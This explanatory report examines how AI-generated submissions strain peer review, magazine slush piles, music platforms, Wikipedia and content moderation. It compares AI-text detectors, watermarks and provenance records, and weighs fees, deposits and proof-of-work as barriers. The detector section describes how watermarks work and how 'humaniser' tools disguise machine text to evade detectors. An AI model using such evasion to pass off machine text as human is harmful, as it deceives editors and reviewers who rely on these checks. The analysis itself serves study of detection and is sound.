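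Agarwal and colleagues said they were judging only a broken promise, not the quality of the reviews. Enforcement also used up reviewers' time in the short run. Area chairs might have to replace the deleted reviews, and some papers that ICML rejected had already received a full set of reviews. The organisers expected some of the punished authors to stop answering messages about the papers they were reviewing. The penalty makes more sense as a deterrent for future years, because a reviewer who risks having a paper rejected has a strong reason to read the papers they are assigned.

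### Worse papers or fairer science?

AI also helps people whose good work used to suffer from poor English. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43 percent on arXiv to 89 percent on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 24 to 46 percent. The doubts about how the study dated AI adoption apply to both groups, so the gap between them may be more reliable than either group's figures. But some detectors are more likely to wrongly flag non-native English as AI-written, which could distort the gap too.

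In the same study, papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Scores from ICLR's 2024 reviews showed the same reversal. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat sophisticated writing as even a rough sign of care, and have to examine the research itself, much as curl's team has to check the substance of polished security reports.

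Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap on different grounds, arguing that AI can now take a researcher from a question to a result in days, and that the cap limits how much science gets recorded to what volunteers have time to moderate. The argument is strong when the papers are sound. A mathematician who proves three good theorems in a month shouldn't have to delay submitting one of them because other people submit junk. But the volunteers' time is limited with or without a cap, and without one, everyone could have to wait.

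How far each side is right probably depends on the field. Weak results are common among the formulaic NHANES papers, and adding reviewers there would mostly mean more people reading the same template. In mathematics, nobody has measured how many of the extra papers contain correct and worthwhile results. If most do, the main problem there is a shortage of reviewers, and the remedy is to find more people or let AI do some of the checking. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another AI conference, has already tried official AI reviews.

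Overload could also undo some of the gains for newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may go by the author's reputation or university instead. Researchers outside well-known institutions would then find it harder to get their papers read properly, even though writing a good paper in English had become easier for them.

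## What has happened to moderation queues and open submission desks?

In February 2023, about 500 machine-written stories led a magazine to close its submission form. In 2026 the music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 machine-made tracks a day and has stayed open. Deezer uses software for the first check, whereas the magazine's staff had to read the submissions themselves. On large platforms, reviewers usually run short of time later, when they have to judge a doubtful post, a complaint or an appeal.

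### From upload to appeal

On most large platforms, software checks new posts first. It compares them with files that moderators have already banned and estimates how likely each post is to break a rule. It removes the clearest cases and sends some of the doubtful ones to human moderators. Users can flag posts that the software let through, which adds to the moderators' queue. Anyone whose post is removed can appeal.

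Automated checks screen AI-generated posts, and a platform can add computers to keep up with them. AI-written flags and appeals are more likely to need a person. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms handle illegal content, requires all but the smallest platforms to have qualified staff supervise appeals rather than let software alone decide them.

Appeals can overload moderators even if nobody posts more. Suppose that software removes 10,000 posts a day, and that moderators review 8,000 others and remove half of them. If users appeal 5 percent of the 14,000 removals, moderators make 8,700 decisions a day, including those on appeals. If chatbots make appeals so easy that users appeal half of the removals, moderators make 15,000 decisions a day, or 72 percent more.

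### Clarkesworld closes its form

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* typically received 1,100 submissions a month, according to Quartz. By noon on February 20, 2023, it had received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, its editor, Neil Clarke, said in an interview (WDIY, *Sci-fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI-generated stories*, 2023). Genuine stories were arriving at roughly the usual rate, so the machine-written ones raised the total by about 70 percent. Clarke closed the submission form that day, after more than 50 submissions came in that morning.

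The people submitting AI-generated stories wanted money. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) wrote that plagiarised stories had been increasing since early in the pandemic, and that chatbots had given the same kind of sender a new tool. Magazines that paid well and took submissions all year suffered most, because websites promoting "write for money" schemes recommended them.

Staff found the stories easy to reject. Clarke called them some of the worst the magazine had seen, but said they "almost doubled our workload", according to Slashdot's *Workers Complain AI is Actually Increasing the 'Intensity' of Their Work*. He had already ruled out AI detectors, which he considered unreliable, and a submission fee, which he thought would keep out too many genuine authors (Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023)).

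### A second queue

*Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions in March 2023. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting AI-generated ones that led to bans. The magazine turned 20 in October 2026, after 241 issues (Liptak, 2026, *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*).

Clarke, who also develops the magazine's submission software, had added an automatic check that moves suspicious stories to a separate queue. He reads that queue himself, so the magazine's first readers never see it. He bans a sender only when he is certain. If he is 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for extra scrutiny next time. When the software has made a mistake, he returns the story to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these stories. The mistake delays the story by anywhere from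 a few hours to a couple of weeks.

Clarke describes the check as a pressure valve that keeps junk from crowding out human work in the main queue. It wasn't meant to save time. By May 2025, it had got the magazine through surges much worse than the one that closed the form. But the second queue has given Clarke substantial extra work, and he has had to put off plans to accept stories in other languages.

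At first, senders submitted stories that AI had written entirely, mostly from outside the United States. By 2025, Clarke was seeing more stories that AI seemed to have partly written or translated, and the United States was their largest source. These suspicious stories rose by about 130 a month in 2025. The magazine's total rose by about the same amount, so the number of apparently human stories barely changed. None of the suspicious stories had a chance of reaching the second round.

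According to Clarke, the arrangement has worked for more than three years. He keeps the details of the check secret so that senders can't get around it, and some AI-written stories presumably slip past him. The system also depends on one editor being willing to read the worst submissions.

Other magazines closed temporarily, and some editors turned to writers they already trusted, according to Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026). Opening for only part of the year gives editors time to catch up but doesn't necessarily leave them less to read. *Uncanny Magazine* received 2,800 stories in one two-week period, according to its editorial *The Uncanny Valley*. *Clarkesworld* takes more than two months to receive that many.

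### Ninety thousand tracks a day

Deezer received about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, 60,000 in January 2026 and 75,000 in April (Music In Africa, *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*). The daily figure is now nearly 90,000, and on peak days AI tracks make up more than half of everything delivered to the service (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

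Almost all of the recent growth in deliveries has come from AI-generated tracks. Their share rose from 39 percent in January to 44 percent in April, while the number of other tracks barely changed, from about 94,000 a day to 95,000.

If each track lasts three minutes, listening to one day's AI tracks would take 4,500 hours, or more than 560 people working eight-hour shifts. Deezer instead uses detection software, and it labels the tracks flagged as AI-generated and leaves them out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. Deezer also sells this software to other companies, so it benefits if people believe that the problem is large and that the software works.

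AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload music and use fake plays to collect royalties. Deezer pays nothing for plays it identifies as fake. In July 2026, it also announced that it would delete AI tracks that had fake plays or that nobody had listened to for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

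Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026). That figure may overstate the number of AI-generated tracks, because in September 2025 Spotify gave the same figure for all "spammy" tracks removed over the previous year, a category that also includes duplicates and very short tracks.

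### When the audience does the sorting

Leaving AI tracks out of recommendations also protects listeners' time. Zou and Xu (2026) explain in *After One-Click Video* why this matters on free video platforms, where viewers do much of the sorting. A platform might show a new video to about 100 people, then to 500 if they respond well, and then to a larger group. If uploads rise tenfold, the platform can either give each video a tenth as many test viewers or make everyone watch ten times as many untested videos.

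Viewers face the same problem as reviewers when good items become rare. In an example from Zou and Xu, a test classifies nine in ten videos correctly. If good videos fall from 5 percent of uploads to 0.05 percent, their share of the videos that pass falls from about a third to less than one in 200.

The percentages are invented, and platforms haven't published figures for this kind of video. But Zou and Xu make science videos themselves, and they report that their team used to spend five days on a five-minute video and can now make three to five in a day. They also argue that if uploads grow a hundredfold, so does the work of checking that each video follows the rules. That is true for moderation software, but it is true for human moderators only if the software keeps sending them the same share of videos.

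### What platforms have to report

Under the DSA, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish a moderation report every six months. They have to disclose how many complaints about illegal content they received, how many users appealed, how long decisions took, how often they relied on software, and how many moderators they have for each language. In the first reports, in 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974.

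It is hard to tell from these numbers whether moderators are overloaded. The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how many items each person reads, how long an item takes or how many are waiting. For decision times, it requires only the median, which can be low even when the queue is long. If software settles 60 percent of complaints within a minute, the median is under a minute, even if the other 40 percent wait a month for a person to review them.

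The rules also don't require platforms to count the posts, complaints or appeals that AI wrote. A rise in appeals could come from chatbots, stricter moderation or more people learning that they have the right to appeal. Outsiders would learn much more if platforms published the number of items moderators read, the average time per item and the age of the oldest unread item.

### Wikipedia's fast deletions

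On Wikipedia, volunteers write, check and delete articles. Anyone can generate a plausible article in a minute, but deleting a disputed one usually takes a public discussion of about a week, during which several people may look up its sources. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's volunteers extended "speedy deletion", which skips the discussion, to AI-generated pages that no human seems to have reviewed. Any editor can nominate a page, and an administrator decides.

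The rule depends on signs that a careful person would have caught before posting. It applies if a page still contains a chatbot's remarks to its user, cites works that don't exist, or cites real works unrelated to the subject. Editors can't use the rule just because the prose sounds like a chatbot's.

The rule favours specificity over sensitivity. Few people leave a chatbot's greeting in an article they wrote themselves, so administrators should rarely delete human work by mistake. But an AI-written article with real, relevant references will pass, even if the person who posted it never read it. As chatbots get better at finding real sources, the rule will probably catch a smaller share of AI-written articles.

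In March 2026, the volunteers went further and banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for copyediting one's own text and for translation. The ban is hard to enforce because editors still have to work out which articles AI wrote.

Wikipedia's public log records deletions and the reasons for them, so anyone can count how often administrators use the 2025 rule. That count wouldn't measure how many AI-written pages they missed, or how much time the rule saved, since volunteers might have deleted many of the same pages under older rules against advertising or hoaxes.

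### False notices, mass flagging and fake reviews

People can also overload moderators by complaining about other people's posts. Under US copyright law, a website that promptly removes material after a complaint is generally protected from being sued over it, so it has good reason to remove the material before checking whether the complaint is valid. The person who posted the material can object, but may then wait two weeks to get it back.

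Software was sending dubious copyright notices on a large scale long before ChatGPT. In 2016, researchers at Berkeley and Columbia published an analysis of a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's search results. About 4 percent targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work, which would be over four million requests if the sample was representative. More than a quarter were of questionable validity. Most of these senders were probably careless, since they had automated their searches for pirated copies and didn't check the results.

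Other senders knowingly make false claims. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, Google accused two people of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of which belonged to competitors. The scheme Google described relied on fake accounts and repeated forms, which don't require generative AI.

Mass flagging works similarly. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds or thousands of complaints against individual critics of the government. The members wanted Facebook to silence the critics, and the moderators' lost time was a side effect.

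A platform can limit that lost time by grouping complaints, so that a thousand flags on one account lead to a single review. AI would be more useful to a hostile group that spread its complaints over many posts and gave a different, plausible reason for each. It could help even more with claims that need an argument, such as defamation. But generative AI played little part in the well-documented cases of false notices and mass flagging, and nobody has published a reliable count of the cases that did depend on it.

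The evidence is somewhat better for fake reviews. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) studied 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. For the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, the study compared reviews linked to a confirmed purchase or experience with unverified reviews, which are easier to fake. After new models came out, unverified reviews became more negative, and the number of reviews rose in short bursts.

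Lerman and colleagues suggest that some firms were using AI to attack their rivals. But the effects were modest, and the researchers couldn't tell which reviews AI had written. They also saw only the reviews Trustpilot had left up. If the site was better at catching fake praise than fake criticism, the remaining fakes would look mostly negative even if firms were generating both kinds.

Trustpilot removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake, and its software finds about 82 percent of those. Of every 1,000 reviews submitted, the software would catch about 49 fakes and Trustpilot would find about 11 in other ways. If people must investigate those 11, a short burst of fake reviews could strain those investigators even if the monthly total hardly changes.

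### Who can afford to close?

A magazine can close to submissions for a few weeks without doing much harm, because writers can send their stories elsewhere or wait. Curl's maintainers took a larger risk when they closed their private form for a month, because a report of a serious flaw could have gone unread. Social media and streaming companies would lose users and suppliers if they stopped accepting new material. They could legally do so, but in the EU they would still have to accept complaints about illegal content already online.

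Many moderation teams and open submission desks limit what people can send. Zou and Xu give two examples. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, partly because its moderators were overwhelmed. In September 2023, Amazon limited each self-publishing account to three new books a day. The limit still allows more than a thousand books a year, so it affects only people who mass-produce them.

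The DSA also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. This should work against a persistent sender with one account, but less well against someone with 65 accounts.

Deezer and *Clarkesworld* both let nearly everyone submit and then divert what looks machine-made. For Deezer, this mostly solves the problem, because an unwanted song does little harm if nobody hears it. But threats and abuse images can hurt someone even if few people see them, so a moderator may still have to look at each doubtful case.

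## Does it help to screen out whatever a machine wrote?

Screening out machine-written items helps when reviewers need to know who or what made an item. The best detectors now rarely flag purely human writing as machine-written, but they are less reliable when a person wrote the text and an AI polished it. They also can't show whether a bug report is accurate or a complaint is justified.

### Detectors, watermarks and signed records

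AI detectors look for statistical patterns that differ between human and AI writing. Some measure perplexity, or how hard each word is for a language model to predict, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on human texts and AI versions of the same material. Pangram, which makes one such classifier, compares the job to identifying an author by their typical choices.

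Detectors need a fairly long passage and up-to-date training. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Pangram's software classified 66 percent of the scientific abstracts the model wrote as fully human, according to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026). The version Pangram released in May 2026 did much better.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the AI company builds into the text. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and the watermarking software uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks, as Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) explains. Someone with the key can't detect the pattern from one word, but over a long passage they can see that the choices match the key too often to be chance.

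Watermarking works only if the company that made the model takes part and lets reviewers check for the mark. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found a text watermark in use in only one leading American model, Google's Gemini. Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with new European Union rules. Heavy rewriting can remove the mark, and it can appear in a person's own writing even if Claude only proofread it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI also marks some of its text, but at first opened its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, according to Vappingo, an editing company.

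A provenance record describes a file's origin. The software that made the file attaches the record and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check that nobody has altered it. The record is lost if any program that handles the file fails to preserve it, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A valid signature or watermark is good evidence that a particular tool handled an item, but the lack of one proves very little, since many tools don't add any.

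### When half the flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of what it flags if machine-written items are rare. If a detector catches 90 percent of machine-written submissions but wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, then on average most of its flags will be wrong when fewer than about 110 of 10,000 submissions are machine-written.

| | 10% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
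|---|---|---|
| Machine-written items caught | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Human items wrongly flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Total flagged | 990 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 52% |

The detector wrongly flags about the same number of human writers in both cases. But in the second, an editor who rejects every flagged submission turns away more human work than machine work.

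Chicago Booth, a business school, describes a proposal for institutions to set a limit on the false positive rate, such as 0.5 percent, before comparing detectors under that limit. At 0.5 percent, more than a third of the flags in the second column would still be wrong. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, roughly what Pangram reports for its own product, only about one flag in 91 would be wrong.

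### How accurate are detectors now?

Companies that sell detectors also publish tests of them. GPTZero, for example, ranks its own product first, ahead of Pangram. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026), by a critic of AI hype, objects that some of Pangram's case studies cover only missed AI text and others only false accusations. A detector that labeled all text human-written would never accuse anyone falsely but would miss all the AI text, so buyers need both error rates for the same kind of text.

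In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews written before 2020 and on AI-generated and AI-polished versions. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 642 abstracts of published papers, and Pangram gave them free access to its software. Also in 2026, the research group Epoch AI had AI models imitate the style of 99 published writers.

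| Text | Tested by | Pangram flagged as AI | GPTZero flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human peer reviews | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1% |
| The same, polished by AI | Saha and colleagues | 3% | 3% |
| Human abstracts, 2013–15 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| The same, rewritten by AI for style | Karr and colleagues | 64% | 38% |
| Fully AI-generated reviews | Saha and colleagues | 98% | 96% |
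| AI imitating a writer's style | Epoch AI | 90% | 89% |

The two studies of edited text probably got such different results because the researchers requested different amounts of editing. Saha and colleagues told the models to improve grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the structure and meaning. Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that sounded more human and made at least some changes. A researcher who has a chatbot fix commas is fairly safe, but one who has it rephrase every sentence may not be.

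People who want to evade detection can use a "humaniser", a program that disguises machine text. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through one, the detectors flagged 4 percent or fewer. Someone who openly used AI to polish their own abstract was therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who had AI write it and then disguised the result. Disguises don't always work, however, and in Saha and colleagues' study Pangram still labelled 93 percent of the disguised AI reviews as wholly or partly AI.

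General-purpose AI models can now detect AI-generated text too. In *Frontier models need only one text* (December 1, 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents and Pangram's latest version flagged none. Both caught 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts. One member of the team works at Pangram. Even with no false positives in 9,687 documents, the true false-positive rate could still be about one in 3,200, which would mean about 23 false accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews.

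Screening anonymous submissions with an AI model also puts their anonymity at risk. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 could name a co-author of 46 percent of recent arXiv papers from a sample of their text.

### Writers working in a second language

Early detectors were badly unfair to people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes a test in which seven detectors misjudged more than half of a set of English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words, and detectors based on perplexity treat predictability as a sign of AI.

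The risk of flagging human writing as machine-written now depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT was released. The false positive rate ranged from zero to 100 percent. After professional editors improved the same manuscripts, some detectors rated them more likely to be machine-written and others less likely. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study didn't include Pangram or GPTZero.

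Pangram says its latest version made no mistakes on 25,996 American student essays, including those by English learners. Emily considers a perfect score suspicious because the essays may have been in the software's training data. But outside researchers have found low error rates on other human writing, so a result close to zero is believable for English.

Detectors' reliability is less certain in other languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers, the opposite of the pattern in English. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that the commercial detector Originality.ai wrongly flagged 88 percent of human-written Arabic articles as AI-written after certain AI models had lightly polished them. A hotline or regulator that receives reports in many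 languages can't assume that a detector's English results apply to all of them.

### NeurIPS rejects 178 papers

In 2026, the NeurIPS Position Paper Track, which publishes arguments rather than experiments, made the best-documented attempt to screen out machine-written submissions. Its rules required people to write the papers, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and made authors declare how they had used it. The chairs argued in a post (NeurIPS, 2026) that anyone who submits machine-written text leaves reviewers to verify it.

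The chairs ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, which splits a paper into passages and classifies each one. With the default passage length of 250 to 350 words, it flagged every passage in 273 papers, or 28 percent, up from 8 percent the year before. As a check, the chairs tested 159 papers that another conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged fewer than half of the passages in each.

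A long passage might contain only a few AI-written sentences, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words, which made the test more conservative. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten papers, and only seven had at least 90 percent of their passages flagged. They also had an AI model edit ten human passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of those with permitted edits such as proofreading.

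They then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Passages flagged | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one over this limit | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors said they hadn't used AI, or didn't declare any use | 22 | Rejected |
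| 80 to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for proof |

The 178 rejected papers made up 18 percent of submissions, and their authors normally had no right to appeal. For the other 123, authors had until June 15 to supply a version history showing that they had worked out the substance before using AI and had checked the text afterwards. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many succeeded.

If each rejected paper would otherwise have gone to three reviewers, the policy saved more than 500 reviews. But the chairs had to run several experiments and read up to 123 sets of drafts. Nobody reviewed the rejected papers, so it's unknown how many were good.

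### What the critics said

One rejected author argued that Pangram's scores were too poorly calibrated to justify desk rejections, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The author ran the software on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24 and 69 percent. These scores don't prove an error, because the chairs may have used AI on those papers. Under the track's rules, a score of 69 percent would have led to rejection only if the authors hadn't declared any AI use.

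Random errors are unlikely to explain many of the rejections. Saha and colleagues point out that their 3 percent error rate applies to short texts, and that a polished paper would almost never have most of its passages flagged by chance if the errors were independent. But they may not be, since a writing style that causes one error may cause others throughout a paper. The rule on co-authors is also harsh. When a paper scored 85 percent, its authors got a chance to provide proof, but not if one of them had another rejected paper.

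The most serious objection is that even a perfect detector would flag people who had AI write up their own ideas. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog divides authors into those who do their own thinking and writing, those who leave most of both to AI, and those who have their own ideas but use AI to write them up. A detector flags the last two groups alike, though reviewers mainly want to avoid papers by people who left the thinking to AI.

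Suppose 40 percent of authors let AI do most of the thinking and 20 percent use it only for the writing. Two-thirds of the flagged papers then deserve rejection. If rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as accepting a bad one, rejecting on a flag alone makes sense only when more than two-thirds of flagged papers are bad, so this case is exactly at the threshold. If the second group grows to 25 percent, the share that deserve rejection falls to 62 percent and the policy does more harm than good. Jessica made up these figures, and still thinks the flood of poor papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI.

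### When origin stops predicting quality

In 2025, AI authorship was a fair sign that a report to curl was worthless. By spring 2026 it was a poor one, because people who found real flaws were using AI too. A filter that blocked every AI-written report that autumn could have rejected the report of a high-severity flaw that Anthropic's scanning service found, along with reports of the 41 real problems that the same service submitted in November.

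Screening for quality will stay useful longer than screening for AI authorship. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) advises journal editors to immediately reject poorly written papers without trying to prove whether AI wrote them. Munger, who edits a journal, guesses that a full review takes 20 times as long as an immediate rejection. But an editor still has to read some of each paper, and fluent prose can hide a weak study. Munger would also accept running every paper through the AI detector Pangram and letting editors decide what to do with the score.

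Another approach is to question authors about their work. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who also worked on the study of polished reviews, picked ten papers headed for immediate rejection and invited their authors to talk. Authors turned up for seven of the papers, and in three of those cases they couldn't answer basic questions about their own paper, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The journal rejected all ten. Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the trial doesn't show whether such interviews can separate good papers from poor ones. Interviews also take far longer than a software check.

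### Which queues should ask?

Whether a machine wrote a submission is worth checking when the venue is specifically seeking human work. A magazine that publishes only human fiction has to check, and the NeurIPS track had to under its own rules. A mistaken flag can badly damage a writer's reputation, so a person should look at the evidence before accusing anyone. Mistakes do less harm at a music service that only stops recommending the flagged track.

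Checking whether a machine made something is also worthwhile when the answer changes what reviewers do next. An insurer needs to know whether a photograph shows a real dent, and analysts at a child-protection hotline need to know whether there is a real child to find. A signed record from the company whose tool made the image could help the analysts, though companies have left most of the AI-generated files they send to NCMEC unlabelled. Some synthetic images depict real children, so analysts should use the answer to guide the investigation, not to decide whether to open the report.

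For most scientific papers, it is better to use a detector to choose which ones need a closer look. ICLR used detectors this way when it screened papers for its 2026 conference, and said it would act only on concrete evidence of a problem, such as an invented reference.

Screening out machine-written text is a poor way to filter bug reports, fraud reports and consumer complaints, because they can be accurate even if a machine wrote them. A security team can run the code that is supposed to trigger a flaw, and a fraud service can check whether a payment took place. Someone who really lost their savings may have asked a chatbot to help describe what happened.

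## Does making submission costlier or harder keep a flood out?

Making people pay, wait or work before they submit something keeps out a flood only if it hinders worthless submissions more than good ones. Asking for a working demonstration of a claim often does this. Limits per account and computational puzzles usually don't, because a determined sender can easily get around them. Nearly every barrier also stops some people who have something important to report.

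### Why effort used to work

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how employers can learn about applicants from a cost that applicants choose to bear. Suppose that a degree leads to a job worth an extra $10,000, and that earning it costs an able student $6,000 in effort and a weaker student $14,000. Only the able student will earn it, so employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If a new technology cuts the cost to $1,000 for everyone, both students will get the degree and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

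Making submission costlier or harder can discourage bad submissions in two ways. Sometimes a genuine submission takes less effort, because someone who has found a real flaw only has to describe it, while someone who hasn't must invent one. In other cases both take the same effort, but the bad one is less likely to earn a reward. Someone will spend a day on a report for an even chance at $1,000, but not for a one-in-a-hundred chance, which is worth $10 on average.

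Language models weakened both filters. They made it easy to invent a plausible flaw, and an average return of $10 per report is worthwhile when a report takes a minute to produce.

### What happened to cover letters

The best measurements of this change come from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a brief letter with each bid. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that wrote the letter for them.

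The researchers had an AI model score letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the job details and whether they had avoided stock phrases. Letters that were nearly identical to another by the same person got no credit for being tailored to the job. The site's click records also showed how long applicants took to apply after opening a job post.

Before ChatGPT, employers paid attention to these letters. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Applicants who spent longer on a letter tended to write a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only a minute and a half on each application, so even very little effort gave employers some information.

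By 2024, the letters had lost most of that information. Letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among the tool's users, the people who spent the least time got the highest scores. A better letter no longer predicted a five-star job. Employers seem to have noticed, because scoring one standard deviation higher now helped an applicant only about as much as lowering the bid by $15. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, while employers hired almost as often as before, so each application's chance of success fell by more than half.

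Galdin and Silbert estimated who lost out by building a model of the market from data before ChatGPT, then simulating it with no letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to charge somewhat more, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to judge by. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, because they paid less for the weaker work.

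These hiring figures are simulated, and the real market probably changed less, since letters kept some of their value. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used data from Freelancer.com, found that employers gave more weight to applicants' past work on the site. It found no evidence of a change in overall wages or in how often jobs were filled. That doesn't rule out Galdin and Silbert's main result, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with less able people.

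The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that, under some conditions, AI can make writing a clearer sign of skill. This could happen if able people got much more out of the tools than others did. But on Freelancer.com, a single click was enough to get a good letter, so freelancers had little chance to show skill.

### Deposits and fees

When AI removes the effort of preparing a submission, an institution can require money instead. Cohen, a programmer, proposes in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that anyone who reports a flaw to a bug bounty put down about $100. Reporters would get it back if they had made an honest effort, even if they were wrong.

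A deposit costs everyone the same at first, but people with weak reports are more likely to lose it. Take a bounty of $1,000 and, for simplicity, suppose that the reporter loses the deposit whenever the report is invalid:

| Chance that the report is valid | Average gain with no deposit | Average gain with a $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | –$89 |
| 5% | $50 | –$45 |
| 25% | $250 | $175 |

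With a deposit D and a reward R, sending a report pays only if its chance of being valid is above D/(R + D). For a $100 deposit, that threshold is about 9 percent when the reward is $1,000, but only about 1 percent when it is $10,000. A program that pays more for serious flaws would therefore also need a larger deposit for them. Otherwise, reporters would have even more reason to label everything critical.

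Cohen's refund policy would protect honest people who make mistakes, but someone has to decide who made an honest effort, which takes time and can lead to arguments. Cohen acknowledges that swindlers could also set up bounties for fake projects and keep the deposits. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, so a program would gain nothing by rejecting a report unfairly.

A deposit makes less sense where there is no reward. Because curl no longer pays for reports, people who put down a $100 deposit there would be risking their own money to do the project a favour.

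Academic conferences have started to charge too. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a fee of $100 for each paper submitted to that AI conference, with an exemption for papers whose authors had no other submissions there. The money supports reviewers. The fee is more than 40 times what it cost to generate a paper with GPT-4o, so it should discourage people from sending a dozen machine-written papers in the hope that one gets in.

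The waiver exempts a newcomer working alone from the fee, but not a student whose supervisor is also listed on a second paper. A fraudster could also avoid the fee by listing a different invented author on each paper, unless the organisers check who the authors are. The conference promised to assess the effects carefully, but doesn't seem to have published any results.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service charges a fee to paid representatives, which are businesses that submit complaints in bulk, while a consumer who complains alone still pays nothing.

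### Making the sender's computer work

A system could require senders to use computing time instead of money, an approach known as proof of work. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a moderately hard mathematical problem before sending an email. In a later version called hashcash, the computer keeps changing a short string of text until a standard formula turns it into a number that starts with enough zeros. Finding such a string takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it almost instantly.

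Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to stop spam in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They estimated that a spammer could run a computer for about $1 a day. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per email, as they once had, spamming would be profitable until the puzzle limited each machine to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds. That limit was about 33 times the 60 or so legitimate emails the average computer sent each day. Because spammers could buy machines up to four times faster than ordinary people's, the real margin was only about eight times normal use.

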